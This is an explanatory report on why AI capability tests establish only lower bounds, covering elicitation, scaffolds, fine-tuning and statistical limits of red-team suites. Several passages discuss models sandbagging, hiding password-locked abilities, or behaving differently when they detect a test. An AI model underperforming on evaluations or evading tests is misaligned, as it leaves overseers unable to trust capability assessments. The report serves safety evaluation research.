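# Upper bounds on what an AI model can do

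## Why a test shows what a model can do at least

A lower bound, or floor, on an AI model's ability is a level of performance that the model has already reached. An upper bound, or ceiling, is a level that somebody claims the model will not exceed under stated conditions. Tests establish floors, but developers and regulators often want ceilings because they want to be able to say, for example, that "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon." This is an inability claim, which means a claim that a model cannot perform a given task to a given standard, no matter who tries or how motivated they or the model may be.

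This report mostly concerns large language models, which produce text, code and commands to other software. Training gives a model its weights, the numerical parameters that "define a model's behaviour" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. How well a trained model performs depends a good deal on its prompt, the text to which it responds, and its scaffold (often called a "harness"), the software that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. People can also change the weights by training the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example solutions, while in reinforcement learning it makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score better.

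Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show its best performance, including all of the above. It can fall short because the testers chose a poor method or because of sandbagging, which means that a model performs below its ability on a test. In the strict sense, the term covers only deliberate underperformance. In AI governance, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards.

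### One success against every failure

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Testers observe only performance.

Suppose a task has a score, for instance the share of attempts that succeed. Let M be the set of permitted methods: the prompts, tools, training, data and computing power that a claim assumes people may use on the model. Let P(m) be the model's score under method m. Its capability on the task, relative to M, is the highest of these scores:

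C = max P(m), over all m in M

A test uses one method m and gives one value of P(m), which is at most C. The highest value from ten tests is still at most C. It equals C only if the testers happened to try the best method, and they can't tell from the scores whether they did.

"The model can do X" to some standard s needs a single m with P(m) ≥ s. "The model cannot do X" needs P(m) < s for every m in M. So one success proves the ability and refutes the inability claim, whereas one failure strikes a single method off a very long list. The list also includes methods that nobody has invented yet, if the developer wants the claim to hold for as long as people go on using the weights. (Floors are not perfectly safe either. A score from a finite number of attempts carries sampling error, and a model sometimes passes a test by a route the testers did not intend.)

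The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about programs in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), writing that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, checking them all would take more than 10,000 years. A language model has even more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), there are 10^20 different four-token prompts, over 5,000 times as many as Dijkstra's multiplications, and testers use prompts longer than that.

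Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box. In *On the reliability of programs* he recommended studying the internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. This advice is easier to follow for programs that people designed with such arguments in mind than for a model's weights, which training produces without anyone planning them line by line.

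*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses "upper bound" for the best performance that agents can achieve under favourable conditions, with human helpers clearing obstacles out of the way. That performance is worth measuring, but the term can mislead, because any score from such a test is still a lower bound on what the agents can do, though a higher one.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows

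In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. One part tested whether models could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a region of memory and corrupt the data beyond it. The model received the full source code of a small program and had to reply with an input that exploited the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on a scale where 1.0 means passing. Meta's researchers concluded that then-current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

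Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, suspected that the fault lay in the test rather than the models. The prompt required a bare answer in a fixed format with no reasoning, which is not how humans find vulnerabilities. They left the models' weights unchanged and built a scaffold named Naptime, which gave the model a browser for the code, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a way to submit solutions for automatic checking. Each attempt could run to 16 steps.

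| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Attempts allowed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, Meta's result | 1 | 0.05 |
| Same prompt, Project Zero's rerun | 1 | 0.02 |
| Same prompt, Project Zero's rerun | 20 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 1 | 0.71 |
| Naptime | 10 | 1.00 |

Under the old prompt, Project Zero saw no complete exploit in up to twenty tries per task. Every solution that prompt produced in the reruns was a partial one, worth 0.50, which the model could get by producing an input of roughly the right length. People usually describe the improvement as a jump from 5% of vulnerabilities exploited to 71% and then 100%, but these figures are average scores that include partial credit, so the 5% overstates the old prompt's success.

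Glazunov and Brand expected the old method to level off around 0.50 however many tries it was given. Even a careful tester who plotted that curve and took the plateau as the model's ceiling would have been wrong by a factor of two, because the prompt caused the plateau.

Small changes could raise a score a lot. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in twenty Naptime attempts, and up to 0.72 once the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. But the scaffold did little for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went from 0.19 to 0.21 at twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of skill before it can use such an environment. They also found that a companion test on memory corruption overstated what models could do at least. Many of the programs contained an easy way to cause a crash that had nothing to do with the intended flaw, and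 removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55.

Glazunov and Brand themselves pointed out that solving small puzzles with a guaranteed bug is far from attacking real software. But within months the project, renamed Big Sleep and now running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unreported flaw in the widely used database SQLite (Willison, 2024).

### Newer models, larger budgets

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model by the field's standards, and the evidence from scaffolds is mixed on whether testers have since learned to get nearly everything out of a model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of programming agents, attributes 0.3% of the variance in success to the scaffold. It attributes only 2.7% to the model, though, so the models it compared cannot have differed much overall. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models under three alternative scaffolds and found none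 that beat a minimal one on the first attempt. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models everyday assistant tasks under five scaffolds, and the scaffolds' average pass rates lay between 42.9% and 45.2%.

Averages are the wrong statistic for a ceiling, however, because an inability claim concerns one model under its best method, and a single model's results can vary widely between scaffolds. In the same ShellBench data, Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 38.1% of attempts under one scaffold and 56.0% under another, with 900 attempts under each. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% or 55.4% on one programming benchmark, depending on the scaffold. Even in BOBA, the most sceptical result, one alternative scaffold lowered a model's score by 29.3 percentage points, and a tester who had only that scaffold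 would have reported a floor 29 points too low. Competent general-purpose scaffolds probably now perform alike for most models, but nobody can identify the exceptions in advance.

Computing power is the larger source of error at the moment. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied the number of tokens an agent may use before the test stops. It measured how long a security task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. An earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved between 10 and 50 million tokens, at an average cost of around $10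 a run, which an attacker could easily afford.

AISI concludes, as the formula implies, that a score is a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. A flat curve shows that a larger budget will not help if the method stays the same. It does not show what a different method would do, as the old CyberSecEval prompt illustrates. AISI nevertheless leans in places towards treating a flat curve as an upper bound, by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising.

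### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

The best-known statement of the asymmetry for AI is *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They say that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability, and that more thorough testing of the current kind would not change this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls the basic point "a commonplace of AI evaluation".

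They start from the premise that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance. A model that fails a test may succeed after further training, with a new scaffold, or when someone interacts with it in a new way. Their main example is the Naptime result. They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in the prompt with no change to its weights. Suppose a dangerous task needs five component skills and a model has four. A tester who sees it fail may conclude that it is incapable, but a user might supply the fifth skill by pasting in the right manual or a few worked examples. A model that narrowly fails at all five could conceivably gain them all in the same way. Testing the components separately would not reveal either possibility.

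From this, Barnett and Thiergart infer that failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. This goes further than the logic of maxima, which shows only that failures don't prove the capability is absent. A long run of failures by skilled people using varied methods surely makes a capability less likely. How much less depends on how likely those methods were to work if the model had the capability. Barnett and Thiergart's premise is that nobody can currently estimate that probability in a principled way. The premise is plausible for unfamiliar tasks but seems weaker for tasks that testers have years of experience with.

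They allow an exception for misuse. If the worry is a human attacker, the only relevant methods are those attackers can actually use, a subset of M called A. If the evaluators' best score is at least as high as the maximum of P(m) over A, then that score is a ceiling on what attackers will get from the model, even though C may be higher. The evaluators therefore need to be at least as good as attackers at eliciting the model's capabilities, but they don't need to find its limit.

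A test can in principle also show the most that attackers could get a model to do, provided the evaluators are at least as good at drawing out its abilities. A developer can help by giving evaluators advantages that outsiders lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the freedom to fine-tune it on the dangerous task. These advantages depend on keeping the weights secret, because a thief would gain them too, and they mostly disappear if the weights are released openly. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they cannot be sure how they compare with a state, because information about its abilities is classified. Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of 2024 did not come close to meeting the condition.

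Barnett and Thiergart allow no exception for a model acting on its own. Such a model might use abilities that its evaluators never found, or might have deliberately underperformed during the test. They grant that fine-tuning may reveal hidden skills when humans have example solutions to train the model on, but doubt that it helps when the skill exceeds anything humans can demonstrate.

### What an inability claim would buy

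People still ask for upper bounds because an inability claim, if true, makes other safety arguments unnecessary. A developer who relies on the model refusing dangerous requests has to show that the refusals survive every trick users think of, and show it again whenever someone publishes a new one. If the model lacks the ability, it does not matter whether the refusals hold, whether someone steals the weights, or what the model is inclined to do. Barnett and Thiergart observe that safety cases often rest on the premise that if a model does not show a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm with it.

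Some company policies have relied on upper bounds. When OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, it stated that it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below on its risk scale after safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). A "medium" rating implies that the model does not reach "high" under those conditions, which a test cannot establish if it shows only what the model can do at least. OpenAI replaced that version of its framework with Version 2 when it launched o3 in April 2025, but any policy with a capability threshold has the same problem with models rated just below it. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, and so cross a threshold that it seemed unable to reach in the test with fewer tokens.

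Upper bounds are needed most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall or monitor after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst such a model could do once people tamper with it. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions. They concede that if a provider cannot bound what others will get out of a model, restricting access is a rational hedge, though it affects harmless users as well as dangerous ones. A credible upper bound would let a developer lift such restrictions, which is a large part of why AISI has drafted a template for arguing that a model lacks a given capability.

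## What a claim of inability says

"This model cannot write malware" is too vague to test. A reader needs to know which task the developer means, how well the model would have to do it, what people may do to the model, how much they may spend, and how sure the developer is. In the notation introduced above, a complete claim has this form:

With confidence q, P(m) < s on task T, for every method m in M that costs at most b.

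Two developers can both say that their models cannot write malware and mean different things by all five letters.

### Task, standard, methods, budget and confidence

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a task needs a way of generating test items and a condition for success on each one. They imagine testing whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If his examiners give him only Yuan vases, the result is evidence about his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. People who test models for dangerous abilities often have to use such substitutes. To support a claim of inability, the substitute should be no harder than the real task, because a model that fails a harder task might still succeed at the real one.

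A model can produce the right output without being able to do the task. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, but nobody would credit it with any ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore uses two thresholds, one near zero for tasks that are practically impossible for a model and a higher one for tasks that it solves reliably. Many tasks lie in between, and how much an occasional success matters there depends on whether the user can recognise it. A model that writes a working exploit once in 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of writing at least one in 3,000 attempts, and an attacker who can run the code will find it. Someone who can't tell a working recipe from 999 faulty ones benefits much less from the same success rate.

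Before a developer can say what people may do to the model, it has to say what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its weights compute, and count everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the method of picking tokens and any filter on the output. If a filter caught every harmful answer, the filtered system would lack the harmful ability, but the model would still have it, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter.

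Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that the testing budget match the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It concedes that there is always another way to improve a model's score, so testers have no natural stopping point. The confidence level matters because a developer who can't rule out every method could still defend a claim such as "we are 95% confident that nobody spending under $1 million in the next two years will get this model to do X".

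### From "not as deployed" to "not after any training"

The set of permitted methods makes the most difference to how strong a claim is.

| Version of the claim | What people may do | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Not as deployed | Use the product with its filters and safety training in place | A prompt that gets round the refusals |
| Not with any prompt or scaffold | Also remove the filters, write any prompt and add any tools | A better scaffold, as Naptime was for GPT-4 Turbo |
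| Not after fine-tuning within a stated budget | Also train the weights, up to a set amount of data and computing power | A training method that achieves more for the same money |
| Not after any training | Train the weights without limit | Any set of weights for the same network that can do the task |

Each version implies those above it, because adding methods to M cannot lower the maximum. The weakest version is the easiest to establish and the least useful, because it holds only while the model keeps refusing.

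The distinction between prompting and fine-tuning is less sharp than the table suggests. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that, under idealised conditions that include unlimited computing power, a model with the whole fine-tuning dataset in its prompt can approximate the fine-tuned model to within a known margin of error. Because of these conditions, the proof does not show that prompts can replace training in practice. But a developer's claim that no prompt will work also has to hold for very long prompts, including some as long as a textbook.

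The claim that a model can't do a task after any training is nearly always false or empty. Training can in principle set the weights to any values, so the claim covers every possible model with the same design. If any of them can do the task, the claim is false, even if the current model is bad at it, and enough training could teach most tasks to almost any large enough network. If none of them can, the claim is true because of the network's size or design, not because of anything this model failed to learn. A developer might try to avoid this problem by excluding training that teaches the model the task. Without an independent test of what counts as teaching, the claim then means only that the model can't do the task until something enables it to.

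### Eliciting and teaching

A useful claim about fine-tuning therefore needs a way to distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching it. Perhaps the simplest proposal comes from *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), which calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

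A model that knows nothing of a rare language can translate it once a user pastes a grammar and a word list into the prompt. An untrained network, whose weights are random numbers, can learn a task through ordinary training. A model whose ability researchers have deliberately hidden can regain it after training on one example. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) describes models with hidden abilities that a password reveals. Most people would say that the grammar and the ordinary training teach something and that the single example does not. But if an ability counts as latent when a prompt can bring it out and absent when only training can, then the ability to translate the rare language was latent all along, and the hidden ability was absent unless some prompt could also unlock it.

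Other proposed dividing lines measure how much somebody had to add.

| Dividing line | Grammar in the prompt | Untrained network | Model restored by one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | None | Usually very many | One |
| Training steps | None | Very many | Few |
| Change to the weights | None | Large | Can be very small |
| Information added | The contents of the grammar, if prompts count | Usually a great deal, with exceptions | Possibly a few bits |

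We can tell the untrained network from the restored model by counting training examples, training steps or changes to the weights. But all three counts wrongly group the grammar case with the restored model, because the model learned from the grammar without any training.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how a single example can have a large effect on a model. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely candidate rules for a task and sees a yes-or-no answer that only one of them predicts. Its uncertainty about the rule falls from 10 bits to zero, although a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit on average. Similarly, a model might respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or with "a simple addition problem". An example shows it which kind of response people want, but it could already do the arithmetic.

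The number of training steps depends on the run's settings, so computing power is a better measure of effort. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if fine-tuning succeeds with a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training, the model probably already had the ability. This seems reasonable for small models. But for a model that cost $100 million to train, 1% is $1 million, which could pay for a lot of teaching.

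*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, too little for much new knowledge. So a large gain in score is poor evidence that fine-tuning taught the model anything. Any fixed number of parameters would still be hard to defend as the line between eliciting an ability and teaching one, because how much each parameter holds varies with the task and the training method.

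### Measuring the information added

Donoway and colleagues measure information more directly, with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL). The experimenter trains a model on examples one at a time and records, before each update, how surprised the model is by the correct answer, in bits. From each of these figures the experimenter subtracts the average surprise of the finished model on fresh examples, and then adds up the differences:

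EDL = Σ (surprise at example i before training on it − average surprise of the finished model)

Suppose two models both start at 9 bits of surprise per answer and end at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. The first model drops to 1 bit right after the first example, so its EDL is 8 bits. The second model's surprise falls steadily over the whole run, so its EDL is about 4,000 bits. Nobody could have told the two apart by their scores before training. The difference in EDL suggests that training elicited an ability the first model already had and taught the second a new one.

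*Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several model families and kinds of task, finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example are enough to elicit much of what the model can do. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance made a later task look like elicitation instead of teaching, and reduced the information the task required by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that EDL tracks what a model already knows.

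The curves also differ in shape: EDL per example falls as the dataset grows in elicitation, because later examples add little, but it can rise at first in teaching. If a task needs 100 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, a learner needs about 520 examples on average to see them all, and the other concepts may not be useful until it has seen the last few. Learning the answer format can make the two curves harder to tell apart, because it produces easy progress early on.

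EDL averages over the test data, which is a drawback for safety. A rule that saves 10 bits on one input in 1,000 adds only 0.01 bits per example, so a dangerous skill that few test questions call for would barely raise it. EDL also depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues have worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning. It measures what training stores in the weights, so the grammar in the prompt has an EDL of zero.

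*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers a measure that can cover prompts. It defines a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a target score. A program that relies on a grammar has to contain it, and a whole grammar book takes up hundreds of kilobytes. For mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to perform strongly. At earlier stages of training, strong performance often required programs of megabytes or gigabytes.

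Limiting the program's length handles the three cases better than the other lines do, but it can still fail for an untrained network. A short program can train such a network to play Go through self-play, because it needs to contain little more than the rules and the training procedure. If only length counts, a network with random weights would therefore have a latent ability to play Go at champion level. The obvious fix is to limit the program's computing power too.

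A harder problem is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Finding a two-kilobyte program proves that the ability was close to the surface, but a search that finds nothing under a gigabyte may have missed a shorter one. "This model would need teaching" is therefore also an inability claim, with the same asymmetry as the others.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, build the budget into the definition. They call the behaviours that a model can practically produce with finite resources its accessible support. Training that makes such behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new ones within reach is creation. Reinforcement learning often does the former even when the results look dramatic. It commonly includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original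 model. Under the best solution to that problem, the odds between a rare answer a and a common answer b change as follows:

log(new odds of a to b) = log(old odds of a to b) + (reward of a − reward of b) / β

If the original model gives the rare answer once for every million times it gives the common one, the rare answer becomes the more common of the two when its advantage in reward exceeds about 14β. A benchmark score could jump at that point, although the original model would have produced the same answer given enough attempts.

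Li and Liu treat long chains of unlikely steps differently. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It will complete the whole chain about once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never. A search procedure that can check each step and keep the correct ones needs only about 200 single-step tries. Li and Liu consider bringing such a solution within reach closer to creating a capability than to eliciting one, even if the model supplied every step. That distinction doesn't matter for an inability claim, because an attacker can run the search too. Their more useful lesson is that a solution is always out of reach relative to a given model, budget and procedure.

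No dividing line between eliciting a latent ability and teaching a new one gives a clean answer in every case, and the best ones combine information with computing power. The distinction matters in practice, according to Donoway and colleagues, because someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more resources, in a more predictable amount. A claim of inability that specifies a resource budget provides most of the distinction's practical value without requiring anyone to settle whether the model already had the ability.

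### Success if the model tried

Philosophers have asked what it is to have an ability. Harding and Sharadin proposed the account mentioned earlier, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They begin with the definition they think most practitioners use, that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least some conditions. This is nearly the same as saying that the maximum C is at least s.

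Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer without doing the addition. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard test of causal reasoning, so its score there was weak evidence that it could reason about causes. Harding and Sharadin therefore count an output only if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at the task. They mean only this by "trying", and it does not require the model to have a mind. In the test they propose, the answer should change when the question changes in a relevant way (24 in place of 23) and stay the same when it changes in an irrelevant one ("plus" in place of the + sign). The evaluator discards the outputs that fail and judges the model on the rest.

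The account explains the distinction between competence and performance. Kevin doesn't lose his ability to judge vases when the light is poor. Likewise, training a model on human preferences mostly changes how often it tries to produce hate speech, not how well it does so when it tries. Refusals are therefore not evidence of inability, even when they fill a whole test. Anyone who reports that a model failed should be able to show that it attempted the task.

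A model that underperforms on purpose is a harder case. Suppose it answers every sum with a number that is one too high. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does, so they pass the test for trying, and the evaluator records them as honest failures. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone will never settle which explanation of an output is best, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model. They also accept that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant, which would leave no irrelevant changes to test with.

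Harding and Sharadin also discuss an old problem for theories of this kind. Safety training might be so effective that no prompt gets the model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it is able to. They are unsure whether the conditional even has a definite truth value here, because their notion of trying is so thin. One repair from the philosophical literature is to ask whether an action that would lead to success is practically available to the model. For a language model, availability could mean the probability that it produces a suitable text, but then we must again decide how low that probability has to be before the model counts as unable.

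For inability claims, the condition about trying seems useful for discounting failures, but using it to discount successes seems risky. A model that recites a memorised recipe for a toxin may have no general ability in chemistry, but the person who receives the recipe can still use it. The account also doesn't remove the need to search over methods, since Harding and Sharadin's procedure returns "not able" only if the model falls short under every set of conditions.

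### What people can get out of a model and what it may do by itself

An inability claim also has to specify whose efforts it covers. Clymer (2025), in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, defines elicitation as a procedure that yields an upper bound, and distinguishes two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get from a model by prompting, scaffolding or training it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst the model might do by itself if something in deployment unlocks behaviour that the tests did not. For either purpose, the developer uses a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person or model it represents.

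Barnett and Thiergart's condition is that evaluators be at least as good as attackers. When the attackers are people, a developer can check this by comparing the two groups' labour and skill. In Clymer's example, 100 full-time contractors play the attackers. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists who might act alone, and each is probably more skilled. They can't match the whole open-source community, but they can read the methods it publishes, as the terrorists can. The comparison holds for a deployment that doesn't change. When methods improve, the developer has to repeat the test, and repeating it helps only while the weights are secure. An open-ended claim about published weights would need a team that could stand in for all machine-learning researchers, and Clymer doubts that anyone could assemble one.

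It doesn't matter here whether the contractors elicited the ability or taught it, because the model's earlier inability wouldn't stop an attacker who could teach it the task for $10,000.

If the concern is the model itself, hiring more contractors does not resolve it. The developer needs reason to believe that the model did its best in the test, or that training left it unable to do otherwise. The model may sandbag, keep an aversion to harmful tasks after training meant to remove it, or imitate humans where another approach would suit it better. Clymer notes that AI agents in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, check their score about eight times as often as human participants do. Fine-tuning such agents on human demonstrations could make them perform worse, and their score would then not be an upper bound on what they can do.

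Eliciting an ability differs from teaching it in this case, because there may be nobody to teach the model the task once it is deployed. Clymer thinks that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Success after such training would be little evidence about whether a model could evade a safety test unaided. The developer can instead train on related tasks and keep the important one for the test, but then the model might underperform on that one alone. For example, if a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, collusion with other models might be one of the test tasks. A model that sandbagged only on collusion would then never receive the training meant to stop it from sandbagging on that task.

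## What repeated failure on tests can show

Suppose a hundred contractors, like those in Clymer's example, spend weeks trying to get a model to do a dangerous task, and it fails every time. The strength of this evidence that the model can't do the task depends on how many attempts they made and how likely their whole approach was to miss an ability the model has. Testers usually report the number of attempts, but the chance of a miss often matters more.

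### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. If a value of p would produce such a run of failures less than 5% of the time, we can reject it with 95% confidence. The largest value that survives solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no success, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%.

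A 1% success rate can be enough for an attacker, because 100 attempts at that rate give a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of at least one success. To be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance, testers have to lower the bound on the success rate to about 0.05%. That takes roughly 5,800 failures, about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker makes.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites, most of which try to provoke harmful answers. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so if a model gives no harmful answers on it, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that such suites are large enough to rule out common failures but several orders of magnitude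 too small to rule out rare, catastrophic ones.

Even these figures hold only if the trials are independent. Test suites often contain many variations of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between the answers, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur would count them as one trial. That trial may well be a better test than a hundred fixed prompts, but the exact upper bound after a single failed trial is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

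The trials also have to resemble the attempts that matter, and use the same method. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test prompts to the prompts people will send, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on failures after release, because they could all come from kinds of prompts the test hardly covers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that even innocent rewordings of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

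They also asked five safety-trained models the same 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The model presumably had most of this information and usually refused to share it, so this isn't evidence about inability itself. But a skill that works one time in a thousand would be just as easy to overlook.

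Angell and colleagues estimated such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. They steered the model's internal activity towards harmful answers, sampled from the steered version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. But the technique requires a version of the model that succeeds more often than the original, and testers who have never seen a success may not know how to build one.

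### The chance that the method misses

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were as well as how many patients took part. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If the trial's blood test can't detect liver damage, it will find none even if a million people take part.

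Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is capable of a task before anyone tests it, and a 20% chance that the whole testing method would miss the ability if the model had it. An incapable model fails for certain. After the tests fail,

P(capable) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

This is a substantial drop from 10%, but more trials with the same method can't lower the figure further. The 20% is the chance that the method never works on this model, perhaps because the scaffold lacks a tool the model needs, in which case every attempt will fail. The table below also assumes that if the method works at all, each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding.

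| Failed attempts | P(capable) if the method has a 20% chance of missing | P(capable) if the method has a 9% chance of missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| 30 | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Nearly all of the drop comes in the first hundred attempts. To get down to 1%, the testers have to cut the chance of a miss to about 9%, which requires a better method. A target of 1% is reasonable if we follow Kaur and base the standard of evidence on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should wait until the odds are 100 to 1 against danger.

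If the starting probability that the model is capable is 50% instead of 10%, failing the same tests still leaves a 17% chance that it is. Lowering that to 1% requires a method that misses the capability, when it is present, only about one time in 100. A developer whose previous model nearly managed the task is probably in this position.

Adding a different method can help a lot. If two methods each have a 20% chance of missing a capability and their misses are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time, and P(capable) falls to 0.4%. I don't expect real methods to be this independent.

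In one of Kaur's illustrations, a failed campaign lowers the odds of danger by a factor of nine, and five independent ones lower them by a factor of about 59,000. Kaur asks for a new operator or random seed each time, with nothing carried over, but that doesn't guarantee independence, because testers who have read the same papers and use the same scaffold tend to share blind spots. For example, new operators using the old CyberSecEval prompt would probably have got complete exploits out of GPT-4 Turbo no more often than Project Zero's reruns did.

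Evaluators therefore need to estimate the elicitation method's reliability, meaning how often it would succeed on a model that has the ability. Kaur recommends measuring this on a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability, and observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Models with deliberately hidden abilities can serve as controls, and researchers have used them to measure how reliably fine-tuning works. However, a control is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real case, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test will make the method look more reliable than it is.

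Without such a measurement, there is little basis for choosing the chance of a miss to use in the calculation. A 50% chance would leave P(capable) at 5.3%, and a 99% chance would leave it at 9.9%, barely below its starting value. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can estimate the chance of a miss in a principled way.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Failures are more informative if testers record how close each one came to success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict the worst result in a large deployment from a small test. For each query they measure p, the probability that a single response shows the behaviour in question. Queries with p = 0.001 and p = 0.000000001 would both look safe if the model answered them once, but the former is much closer to causing trouble. They convert p into a score:

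ψ = −log(−log p)

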